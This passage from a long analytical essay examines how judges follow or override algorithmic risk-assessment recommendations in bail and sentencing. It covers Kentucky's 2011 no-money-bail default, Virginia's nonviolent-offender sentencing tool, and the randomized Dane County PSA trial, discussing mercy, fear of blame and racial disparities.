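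These groups are broad, however. Lesser charges include shoplifting and some assaults, so a judge who thought jail out of proportion for shoplifters would still look like a poor predictor within that group. The test also covers only one characteristic at a time, so it could miss a judge who was lenient only to young people on minor charges. Most importantly, Angelova and colleagues report no separate results for employed defendants or for parents, although they mention jobs and families as aims that judges might pursue against the law. Nearly two thirds of the surveyed judges gave more than the median weight to whether a defendant was a parent, with no difference between the better and weaker predictors. Some may have thought that parents were more likely to come back to court, while others may have wanted to keep a family together.

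Mercy of that kind could explain part of the 2.4-point gap, but only through lenient overrides, which are fewer than half of the total. It can't explain why a judge would detain someone the tool recommended releasing. The treatment of homeless defendants is especially hard to explain as mercy. Judges were 12 to 14 points less likely to release them than other defendants with the same risk score and similar records. The judges may have believed that people without an address would be hard to find, which is a judgment about risk, but they were not making allowances for hardship.

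The lenient overrides also had benefits that a misconduct rate doesn't measure. Of the people whom judges released against a recommendation to detain, 29 per cent missed court or were arrested, about twice the rate among defendants released on the tool's advice. The other 71 per cent, more than 2,200 people, awaited trial in freedom without recorded misconduct. Whether their freedom was worth some 900 cases of misconduct is a question of values, and a judge could reasonably decide that it was. But the comparison shows that most of the judges could have released just as many people with less misconduct by choosing different defendants.

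Attention to a defendant's circumstances also doesn't seem to have made prediction worse. The judges who predicted better asked about illness, addiction and ability to pay, and ordered treatment where others demanded cash. Nussbaum's merciful judge considers the same facts. A survey of 28 people is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to doubt that a judge must choose between sympathy and accuracy.

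### Judges facing re-election

Judges made lenient overrides less often when they had the most to lose from them. In the elections study, 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election in 2017, in competitive partisan races. Angelova and colleagues compared them, quarter by quarter, with the judges who were not on the ballot. Just before the vote, the candidates became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but they returned to their earlier behavior soon afterwards.

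Over the whole period, the two sets of judges released almost the same share of defendants with detention recommendations, 68 and 67 per cent, so the candidates were not unusually severe. The most likely explanation is fear of blame. If a judge releases someone with a score of 6 who then commits a violent crime, an election opponent can use the ignored recommendation against the judge. An opponent is unlikely to campaign on the jailing of a harmless defendant.

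The candidates may have been releasing people out of principle even though they released fewer people under pressure, because public scrutiny can reduce mercy as easily as carelessness. If scrutiny had mainly reduced carelessness, the additional detentions should have prevented a noticeable amount of misconduct. But pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the tool more closely before an election put more people in jail without making the city measurably safer.

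## Kentucky's bail recommendations and the judges who set them aside

Fear of blame could explain why judges in that city followed detention recommendations more closely before an election. Kentucky offers a better test. In 2011, its legislature began recommending leniency to judges who already had access to risk scores, without changing the scores.

### A default of no money bail

Judges in Kentucky usually make bail decisions by phone. An officer of the state's pretrial agency interviews the defendant in jail, adds up a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge hears about the charges and the alleged incident and decides in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant and before any prosecutor has reviewed the case. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes this system and studies decisions judges made under it between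 March 2011 and June 2013.

The tool in those years scored defendants from 0 to 24 using 12 yes-or-no questions. Another pending case added seven points, an earlier conviction for escape added three, the lack of a verified local address added two, and having no means of support added one. Being the main carer of a child counted as support, so the formula already gave a little credit for something that might make a judge more lenient. Officers told judges only the defendant's level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

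Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade and was straining the state budget. The legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011 and made release without money bail the default for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who wanted money bail anyway only had to give the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The bill made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

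The new default was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had required no money in only 32 per cent of cases just before the reform. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching their existing habits would have covered scores below 4, while the legislature's covered scores below 14.

Kentucky recommended only leniency, so every override was harsher than the recommendation and none could be an act of mercy. A judge who felt sorry for a moderate-risk defendant could follow the recommendation. A judge who released a high-risk defendant without money bail wasn't overriding anything, because the state made no recommendation in those cases. The overrides can help explain why judges stay harsh when the state recommends leniency.

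### Most judges carried on as before

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The share actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below 63 per cent. The 37 points represent all the defendants who had been staying in jail, so the estimate assumes that only money bail was keeping them there.

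The median judge granted release without money bail to 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation nearly two thirds of the time. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges required money bail from or detained about 40 per cent of the people the tool recommended for release.

Kentucky's judges also differed from one another, with some letting more than 70 per cent of these defendants go without paying and others almost never doing so. Judges in different counties see different defendants, which could explain part of that range but hardly all of it. Much of the rest is noise, even if each judge consistently followed a principle.

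Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and both governors in that period championed reform, whereas most state judges have to worry that voters or legislators might call them soft on crime. The comparison is only suggestive, since New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time.

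### The same risk levels, with a recommendation attached

Judges changed their decisions in 2011 by more than the small rise in releases suggests. Albright compares how often they granted release without money bail before and after the reform, using high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. If judges had become more lenient that summer for some unrelated reason, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. The data cover more than 130,000 decisions and exclude offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since that change could have altered the mix of people in jail.

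For low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, an increase of roughly half. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Total releases probably grew much less, because many of the defendants newly excused from paying bail would have found the money. The difference is large for those who can't pay. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial.

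The recommendation may not deserve all the credit for the increase. The law also made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to information they had previously ignored. To separate the two effects, Albright looks at defendants on either side of the tool's cut-offs, who have nearly the same score but different labels. The table gives the difference in how often judges granted release without money bail to people just below and just above each cut-off, in percentage points:

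| Cut-off | What differs across it | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / moderate (5 or 6 points) | Label only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate / high (13 or 14 points) | Label; more felony records above the line; after the reform, the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation, *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and *F* the effect of the additional felony records among people just above the upper cut-off. After the reform, all three contribute to the difference there:

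*R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7

Before the reform there was no recommendation, and judges considered the label in only some share of cases, *ω*:

*ωL* + *F* = 6.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *R* + (1 − *ω*)*L* = 6.2. *ω* can be estimated from the lower cut-off, because defendants on both sides of it always had the same recommendation or none. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before every judge had to consider it and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. Substituting 0.8 for *ω* gives *R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*.

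A felony record presumably doesn't make judges more lenient, so *F* is at least zero, which means *L* is at most about 8.1. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted release without money bail to only 16 per cent of defendants just above the upper cut-off, so the recommendation raised that rate for borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

That range reflects uncertainty about how much the label mattered, but it doesn't include sampling error. Albright had less than three months of pre-reform decisions because the state revised the scoring formula in March 2011, and few defendants score as high as 13 or 14. The calculation also assumes that judges who had ignored the labels would respond to them the same way as judges who had used them.

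A simpler check gives more confidence in the result. About 7 per cent of cases involved people accused of misdemeanours who scored zero because they had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges could have learned almost nothing new from seeing these people labelled "low risk", yet the share released without money bail rose from 66 per cent before the reform to about 81 per cent afterwards.

### Sharing the blame

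Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from criticism. If a judge requires no money and the defendant commits a crime, people can see the mistake and will blame the judge. If the judge sets bail that the defendant can't afford, nobody can show that he would have behaved well if released. If the defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge at least looks suitably strict.

In the model, *p* is the chance of misconduct if the judge asks for no money and *B* is what the blame for it would cost her. The chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail is *q*, and *K* is what jailing him costs her. She sets money bail when

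*p* × *B* > *q* × *K*

For example, let *q* be 0.5, *K* be 4 and *B* be 10. The judge will set money bail for anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. Suppose the legislature then recommends leniency, so she can say after a bad outcome that she followed the law. If this halves *B* to 5, her limit rises to 40 per cent. A defendant with a 30 per cent risk, who would have needed money bail before, now goes home without paying, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

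If the recommendation affected judges only by informing them about risk, it should have changed nothing in cases where they already knew the risk level. But judges became more lenient in those cases, which fits the blame explanation. Reports from New York also fit it. When the state restricted bail, New York City judges reportedly routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

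But Albright infers the motive from judges' decisions. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they respect the legislature, which can legitimately guide them on how much risk to accept. Others may have found it easier to accept a default than to give even a short reason for rejecting it. Albright also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that judges' sentences followed the range recommended by sentencing guidelines even when someone had miscalculated it. Deference or habit could explain that result as easily as fear.

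The behaviour of judges facing election in the mid-Atlantic city suggests that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame rather than out of respect for them, since respect wouldn't ordinarily peak just before a vote. A stronger test in Kentucky would be whether the recommendation had more effect in cases that newspapers were likely to cover, or on judges whose seats were at risk.

If Albright is right, some of the harshness in bail decisions comes from judges protecting themselves, a motive separate from prejudice or mistakes about risk. Self-protection is an omitted payoff, like Judge Brooks's sympathy for the young, but it benefits the judge.

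The model also implies that the judges who changed their decisions were already somewhat reluctant to jail people. If *K* were zero, a judge would set money bail for anyone who posed any risk, however small the blame. Albright treats *K* as a matter of reputation too, but concern for the defendant would have the same effect. A judge who thinks jail would be cruel or pointless for someone, but is afraid to say so, can act on that view with less risk once the state has recommended it.

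A recommendation to detain, by contrast, discourages release, because rejecting it invites more blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed. Critics said, in part, that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. US immigration officials used a tool that once recommended release for some detainees. David Hausman found that they cut their release rate by half after the agency removed that option. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

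Harsh bail decisions that protect a judge may also protect the public. Another Kentucky programme provides some evidence on this. It took the decision away from judges and automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, finds that the programme cut the hours these people spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by 0.7 points, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance. For this group, the earlier caution had prevented some missed court dates but had little detectable effect on crime. The results could differ for the moderate-risk defendants whom the 2011 recommendation covered.

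### Why the racial gap widened

The 2011 recommendation was the same for everyone with a given score, but white defendants gained more from it. Albright reports in the 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that, among defendants with identical scores, the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants in how often judges released them without money bail. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

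An invented example shows how this can happen without any judge treating the races differently. Judge Ellis hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and Judge Ford hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants, all with the same score. At first both judges release 30 per cent of each group without money bail, so there is no racial gap. Then the state recommends leniency. Ellis raises her rate to 50 per cent for everybody and Ford changes nothing:

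| | White defendants released without money bail | Black defendants released without money bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Ellis | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Judge Ford | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Both | 46% | 34% |

A 12-point gap has opened between Black and white defendants, although each judge still treats both groups alike. Assigning cases in rotation within each court would not close it if Ellis and Ford sat in different counties. Megan Stevenson found a pattern of this kind in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges in rural counties, where more of the defendants are white, relaxed money bail more than judges elsewhere.

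Whether this amounts to discrimination depends partly on why judges like Ford didn't respond. The reason could be unrelated to race, such as a local habit of setting bail by the charge. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. If voters there are quicker to condemn a judge for releasing a Black defendant, or if judges believe they are, then prejudice outside the courtroom is affecting bail decisions. A judge could treat all her defendants alike and still be harsher to all of them because many are Black.

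Differences between judges were only part of the explanation. Albright's earlier paper on the reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), also found that the same judge was more likely to override the recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one. Judges did not see the defendants, but the paperwork listed their race, which a name and a county can also suggest.

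Two people with the same score don't necessarily pose the same risk, so this comparison is a weaker test for unwarranted disparity than the one Arnold and colleagues applied in New York. A judge might have heard something in the police account of an incident that justified requiring money bail from one defendant and not the other. But such details could explain the pattern only if they counted against Black defendants more often than against white defendants with similar records, and if they were good predictors of who would miss court or commit a crime.

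## Virginia's sentencing tool and leniency towards young defendants

Sentencing leaves more room for mercy than bail does, because the judge can reduce a punishment. Virginia has given judges risk scores at sentencing statewide since 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used these scores. Judges systematically departed from the tool's recommendations, most notably by being lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rates as especially risky. This pattern suggests that judges had aims besides preventing crime.

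### A tool for keeping people out of prison

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. The state then needed to free prison beds. *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, describes fears that the prison system would otherwise collapse financially. The legislature set a goal of diverting the lowest-risk 25 per cent of drug and property offenders who were heading for jail or prison. It told a new Sentencing Commission to build a tool to identify them.

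The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which characteristics were associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. According to the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, the resulting tool scores the type of offence, any additional offences, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier adult jail or prison terms add only nine.

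Virginia's sentencing tool applies only to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends "alternative punishment". This means probation or something similar for a defendant facing a year or less in jail, and can also mean a shorter stay in jail for one facing a longer prison term. Otherwise the box stays empty and the ordinary guidelines sentence stands.

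Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them must give a written reason. For low-risk defendants, both the ordinary sentence and an alternative to jail comply with the guidelines. A judge can therefore reject a recommendation for leniency without explanation, but must justify sparing a higher-risk defendant jail.

Some of the leniency and harshness described here comes from prosecutors rather than judges. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and in many of these the prosecutor and defence have already agreed on a sentence. The judge has to approve it, so both sides bargain with the judge's habits in mind.

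### Small effects that faded

Stevenson and Doleac first compared people with scores just above and just below the cut-off, who should differ little except in the recommendation. Among the 9,404 defendants scored in the tool's first two years, those just above the cut-off got sentences about 1.75 months longer, compared with an overall average sentence of 10.7 months (Stevenson and Doleac, online appendix, 2023). In the 2019 version of the paper, they were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. There was no sign that officials had nudged scores across the cut-off.

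The study compared eligible cases before and after the tool's adoption, using ineligible felony cases to account for general changes in sentencing. Across 64,675 cases, incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, sentences grew by about 4 per cent, and new felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points. Chance could explain each of these changes. If the three years are counted from release instead, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The 2019 version, which used a slightly longer period, reported a statistically significant rise of about one point in its main estimate. Neither version found a clear gain in public safety.

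The tool did not reduce incarceration, its main purpose, even though judges paid attention to it. After its adoption, the link between predicted risk and sentence length grew stronger by roughly a quarter. Judges also seem to have treated an empty recommendation box as advice, giving longer sentences to people for whom the tool had recommended nothing new.

Something similar happened with a separate tool for sex offenders, which Virginia adopted in 2001. A high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) describes a 2004 appeal by a man whose risk score had lengthened his recommended sentence. The Virginia Court of Appeals upheld the sentence because the trial judge was free to use or ignore the recommendation. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at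 Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports that sentences for rape fell after the tool was introduced, even though it could only recommend harsher sentences, while those for sexual assault rose. In their 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac suspected that a low score had given judges political cover for leniency, much as Albright argues for Kentucky's recommendations.

In the early years judges followed only 44 per cent of the nonviolent tool's recommendations for diversion, so more than half of its low-risk defendants received a harsh override. The share diverted later gradually fell to between 35 and 40 per cent. The jump in sentences at the cut-off also shrank, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, puts the share diverted in 2016 at 42 per cent and reports extremely wide variation between judges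 and between court circuits. Most judges surveyed for the article also said that their areas lacked adequate alternatives to prison. Some harsh overrides may therefore reflect a lack of treatment programmes rather than the judge's view of the defendant.

Judges may also have found the scores not very informative. The nonviolent tool's AUC is 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that used much more information, but its AUC was only 0.591. The tool covers a fairly uniform group of offenders, which makes them hard to rank by risk.

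### Different sentences at the same score

The published appendix compares the sentences of defendants with equal risk scores. The second column of results also holds constant the guidelines sentence, the judge and the machine-learning model's prediction:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence, same risk score | Difference with the further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | −25% | −23% |
| Female | −17% | −12% |
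| Married | −8% | −8% |
| Unemployed | −4% (could be chance) | −7% |
| Black | +27% | +13% |

In these percentages, a sentence without jail counts as two weeks, so they reflect both whether judges locked someone up and for how long.

Two defendants can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose a 21-year-old and a 45-year-old score the same, the first mostly because he is young and the second because he has been to prison several times. A judge who took the record seriously and ignored age would give the younger man the shorter sentence. In the table, this would look like leniency towards the young, even though the judge had only not counted his age against him.

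The same could be true of unemployment, which presumably raises the score, as it does in most such tools. But this explanation can't account for judges being more lenient to women and married people than to others with the same score. If the tool already gives these groups lower scores, a judge who ignored sex and marriage would be harsher to them instead.

### Youth as a risk factor and a reason for leniency

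Of the ways Virginia judges depart from the sentencing tool's recommendations, leniency towards young defendants is the most plausible example of principled mercy. Youth is among the strongest predictors of new crimes, so a judge concerned only with public safety would jail many young people. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for less punishment. Every state has a separate juvenile justice system, and several have special rules for defendants up to 21 or 25. The usual argument is that young people are impulsive and easily led by their friends, and so less to blame for what they do.

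Judges were also consistently more lenient towards young defendants, a pattern that passing moods would not produce. In the 2019 version, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older people with the same score and guidelines sentence. This was true both of defendants recommended for diversion and of those who were not, only 16 per cent of whom avoided incarceration. Judges therefore made fewer harsh overrides and more lenient ones for the young.

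Some judges may have underestimated how often young people reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, given the long tradition of leniency, but they infer the judges' motive from the sentences. A judge might also believe that most young offenders grow out of crime and that prison would make this harder. That belief is partly a prediction, but it covers a longer period than the tool's three years.

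If youth lessens blame, Murphy would call the shorter sentence just rather than merciful. Either way, the judge's leniency reflects an omitted payoff, a goal that the tool's risk score leaves out, as does the hypothetical Judge Brooks's reluctance to jail anyone under 25.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest in the 2019 version that the same reluctance affects bail, so studies such as the New York simulation may have overestimated judges' prediction errors. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the results from the mid-Atlantic city don't support it well. Most bail judges there did worse than the algorithm even when Angelova and colleagues compared young defendants only with one another.

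The tradition also doesn't match the tool's age brackets. Few people think a 28-year-old thief is less to blame because of his age, yet he gets the same 13 points as a 19-year-old. If judges' leniency comes from a view about blame, it should fade through the twenties. The published appendix gives results for defendants under 23 and for everyone under 30, but not separately for those in their late twenties.

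Judges were more lenient towards young defendants than the tool's scores implied, but harsher than they had been before the tool arrived. Defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. Their sentences rose by about 0.9 months, from an average of 8.7 months, while older defendants' sentences hardly changed on average.

A judge who was sure that youth lessens blame would have had no reason to change. Some judges may have learned how strongly age predicts reoffending and decided to give more weight to public safety. Others may not have known how much the score reflected age. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) summarizes an argument by Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin about a judge who is told that a young woman is "high risk" but knows little about how the score works. The judge may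 take the label as evidence about her character when much of it reflects her age. In a news release quoted by The Washington Informer, Stevenson said that some people get such a label mainly because they are 19. In Virginia the full worksheets were available, but a judge had to turn past the cover sheet to see them. The empty box could have led a judge to punish a defendant for being young, when his youth would normally have earned him some leniency.

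### Marriage and unemployment

Among defendants with equal scores, the unemployed got shorter sentences, although a preference for people like themselves might have led judges to favour those with steady jobs. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may sympathize with people who sell drugs or steal because they are poor, which would be a form of mercy. But judges may equally have ignored employment, in which case unemployed defendants would get shorter sentences than others with the same score only because the tool had raised their scores for being unemployed.

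Leniency towards married defendants is harder to interpret. A judge may want to spare the defendant's husband or wife, which would be mercy towards the family as much as towards the defendant. The judge may think a spouse will keep the defendant out of trouble, which is a judgment of risk. Or the judge may just find married people more respectable. There is little evidence that risk explains the leniency, because the difference was still about 8 per cent after controlling for the prediction of a machine-learning model that took marital status into account. But that model predicted poorly, so judges could have noticed something useful about particular marriages that it missed.

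If respectability explains the leniency, then the leniency is tied to class and race. Marital status and employment are among the four factors that contribute most to the gap between Black and white defendants' risk scores. A married defendant may benefit twice, from a lower score and from a judge's leniency toward married people.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that, when sentencing women, judges worry about separating mothers from their children. Comparing mothers with childless women, and with fathers raising children alone, would help test that.

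### Longer sentences for Black defendants

About half of the 27 per cent difference for Black defendants is explained by the guidelines sentence, which reflects the offence and the record, and by which judge heard the case. The remaining 13 per cent is a difference between defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

The lawful aims of sentencing don't easily explain the harsher sentences for Black defendants. The guidelines sentence is a rough measure of what the offender deserves and of what the state thinks necessary to deter others. The difference persisted among people with the same prediction from the machine-learning model, which included race as a predictor. It is therefore hard to explain as protecting the public from a risk of reconviction that the scores understated for Black defendants. The harsher sentences also went beyond what statistical discrimination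 would have produced in a judge who predicted as well as the model.

The model's weakness matters here too, since judges may have known things about risk or the offence that no worksheet recorded. To explain the racial gap, those facts would have to count against Black defendants regularly, even among people facing the same recommended sentence. Biased records could also hide some discrimination, as they could in New York. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a study of COMPAS data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that police arrest Black people more readily. They suspect a similar bias in convictions, which Virginia's tool predicts.

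Versions of Stevenson and Doleac's paper differ on where the racial disparity arose. Among defendants with higher risk scores, the 2019 version found that judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones, but it found no clear difference among those recommended for diversion. According to another version of the abstract, quoted by the AI Incident Database, judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was white.

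Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, re-analysed Virginia sentences from 2000 to 2004 and found the same pattern among the judges whose racial fairness worsened most after the tool arrived. They measured fairness by comparing Black and white defendants who did not reoffend, which comes closer to measuring unwarranted disparity than comparing people with equal scores. Fairness fell by this measure for nearly all of the 170 judges they evaluated. But they had to estimate each judge's earlier habits with a statistical model, and the data averaged only about 110 cases per judge.

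Stevenson and Doleac's before-and-after comparison shows no clear change in the statewide racial gap. Sentences for Black defendants rose by about 0.6 months relative to white defendants, with a standard error of 0.4. In the 2019 version, though, the gap widened by about 17 per cent in sentence length in the courts that responded most to the tool. The most cautious reading is that Virginia's judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly and continued to do so after the scores were introduced.

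### If judges had always followed the tool

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if every low-risk defendant had been diverted. The answer depends on what diversion means for someone facing prison, and on whether higher-risk defendants keep the sentences judges gave them or all get the average for their score and guidelines sentence. The appendix tries four versions. The last two columns show how the gaps between groups would have changed, and an asterisk marks results that could be chance:

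| Low-risk defendants | Higher-risk defendants | Incarceration | Sentence length | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black relative to white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jail | Judges' own sentences | −19 points | −40% | +42% | +18% |
| No jail | Average sentence | −7 points | −51% | +74% | +6%* |
| 12 months in jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Judges' own sentences | −7 points | −12% | +23% | +5%* |
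| 12 months in jail if facing prison, otherwise none | Average sentence | +5 points | −20% | +42% | −7%* |
| *What actually happened* | | +1 point* | +4%* | +13% | +4%* |

Sentences would have been shorter in every version, and incarceration would have fallen in all but one. The exception is probably an artefact of using average sentences. These are never zero, so the method counts as jailed the roughly 16 per cent of higher-risk defendants whom judges had spared jail. Harsh overrides were therefore the main reason the tool did not reduce the prison population.

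Young defendants would have fared worse in every version, because fewer of them score below the cut-off. They do worst when higher-risk defendants get average sentences, because judges can then no longer be lenient with them. The same change helps Black defendants, whose sentences relative to white defendants' come out about 12 points lower than with the judges' own sentences. In Virginia, judges' discretion over higher-risk defendants therefore helped young defendants but hurt Black defendants, and many defendants were presumably both.

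The 2019 version included only the effects by age and race. It reported that full compliance would have raised young defendants' relative chance of incarceration by 15 points and Black defendants' by 3.7 points, though the racial result was sensitive to how the simulation treated people facing prison.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that strict adherence also raises recidivism slightly in the published simulation, a result they describe as tentative. The selective labels problem applies here too. In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac declined to estimate what the low-risk defendants whom judges locked up would have done on probation, because they thought it too speculative. The simplest assumption is that these defendants would have behaved like diverted defendants with the same score. If judges locked up the riskier defendants at each score, that assumption would understate the increase in recidivism.

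Later records help only a little. Ge and colleagues note that more than 99 per cent of the eligible defendants in their data were free by 2010, so researchers can check for reoffending after release in nearly every case. But by then, those who had been locked up were older and had served their time.

The comparison at the cut-off gives some indication of whether freeing them earlier might have led to more crime. In the 2019 version, defendants just above the cut-off, who were jailed more often and for longer, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. An effect that large is hard to believe, because incarceration differed by only 6 points and new convictions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The comparison supports the prediction that diverting more people would have led to some additional crime, but not any particular estimate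 of how much.

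## Controlled experiments: a courtroom trial and studies with hypothetical cases

Virginia introduced its tool statewide all at once, so Stevenson and Doleac had to infer how judges would have sentenced the same people without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided that problem by randomizing whether the official setting bail saw a risk score. Human judgment looked much better there than in the mid-Atlantic city.

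### The Dane County trial

At a first hearing in Dane County, a judicial officer called a court commissioner chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, the local name for release on recognizance. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab picked half the hearings at random. In those, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA scores and a recommendation. In the other half, nobody in court had them, but the researchers could still work out what the tool would have recommended.

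Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, using only each defendant's first arrest during the study. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the full breakdown in an earlier version of the paper:

| Tool's recommendation and commissioner's decision | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
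| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. It hardly changed the share of defendants required to post cash bail, which was about a quarter with or without the score.

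Dane County commissioners' decisions differed from the algorithm's advice in 30.1 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen the advice and in 24.5 per cent when they had. Most of their overrides were therefore probably decisions they would have made anyway.

When the commissioners did see the advice, they rejected 48 per cent of recommendations for cash bail and 11 per cent of recommendations for a signature bond. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected detention and release recommendations at almost the same rates, 54 and 12 per cent. But 70 per cent of the Dane County overrides were lenient, while most of the city's were harsh. The Dane County tool recommended the harsher option for more than a third of defendants and the city's for only about a sixth, so the commissioners had many more chances to be lenient. The mix of lenient and harsh overrides therefore reflects where a committee set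 the cut-off as much as it reflects the character of the judges.

### No gain in accuracy

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A missed rearrest occurs when the commissioner grants a signature bond and police arrest the defendant again. Needless cash bail occurs when the commissioner demands money from someone who would have avoided rearrest on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, the records show only missed rearrests.

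Randomization gets around this. Suppose each half of the trial contains 700 people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners grant signature bonds to 560 of them without the tool and 580 with it, needless cash bail falls from 140 cases to 120. The researchers can estimate this difference of 20 without knowing the total of 700, because the random split makes the total about the same in both halves, so it cancels out.

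By this method, seeing the tool's output did not significantly change either kind of error, for defendants as a whole or for men, women, white or non-white defendants separately. It also did not make the commissioners noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

These results come from interim data covering about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The final results point the same way. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. Most of the others affected had to post $500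 or less.

Police made new arrests in 28 per cent of the cases with the tool and 27 per cent of those without it, which was not a significant difference. There was also no significant difference in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA may have sorted defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under, say, a low cash bail. The rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If that is right, the commissioners' overrides, whether harsh or lenient, made very little difference to safety.

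The county had kept the tool without waiting for these findings. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

The trial has limits besides the interim data. It took place in one county, and the analysis treats the decision-maker as a single judge with and without the tool, so it can't separate good commissioners from bad ones, which the mid-Atlantic study could do with its 62 judges. The analysis also leaves out other conditions, such as drug testing and orders to stay away from someone.

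The method also assumes that defendants don't know whether the commissioner has the score, which can't have been true at every hearing. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases, including an alleged attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the public defender asked for a second chance. The official called it "a close call", then ordered a signature bond and said in front of the defendant that he would go along with the assessment. His decision was more lenient than the prosecution wanted, but a count of overrides would record only that he agreed with the tool.

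### The commissioners against the tool alone

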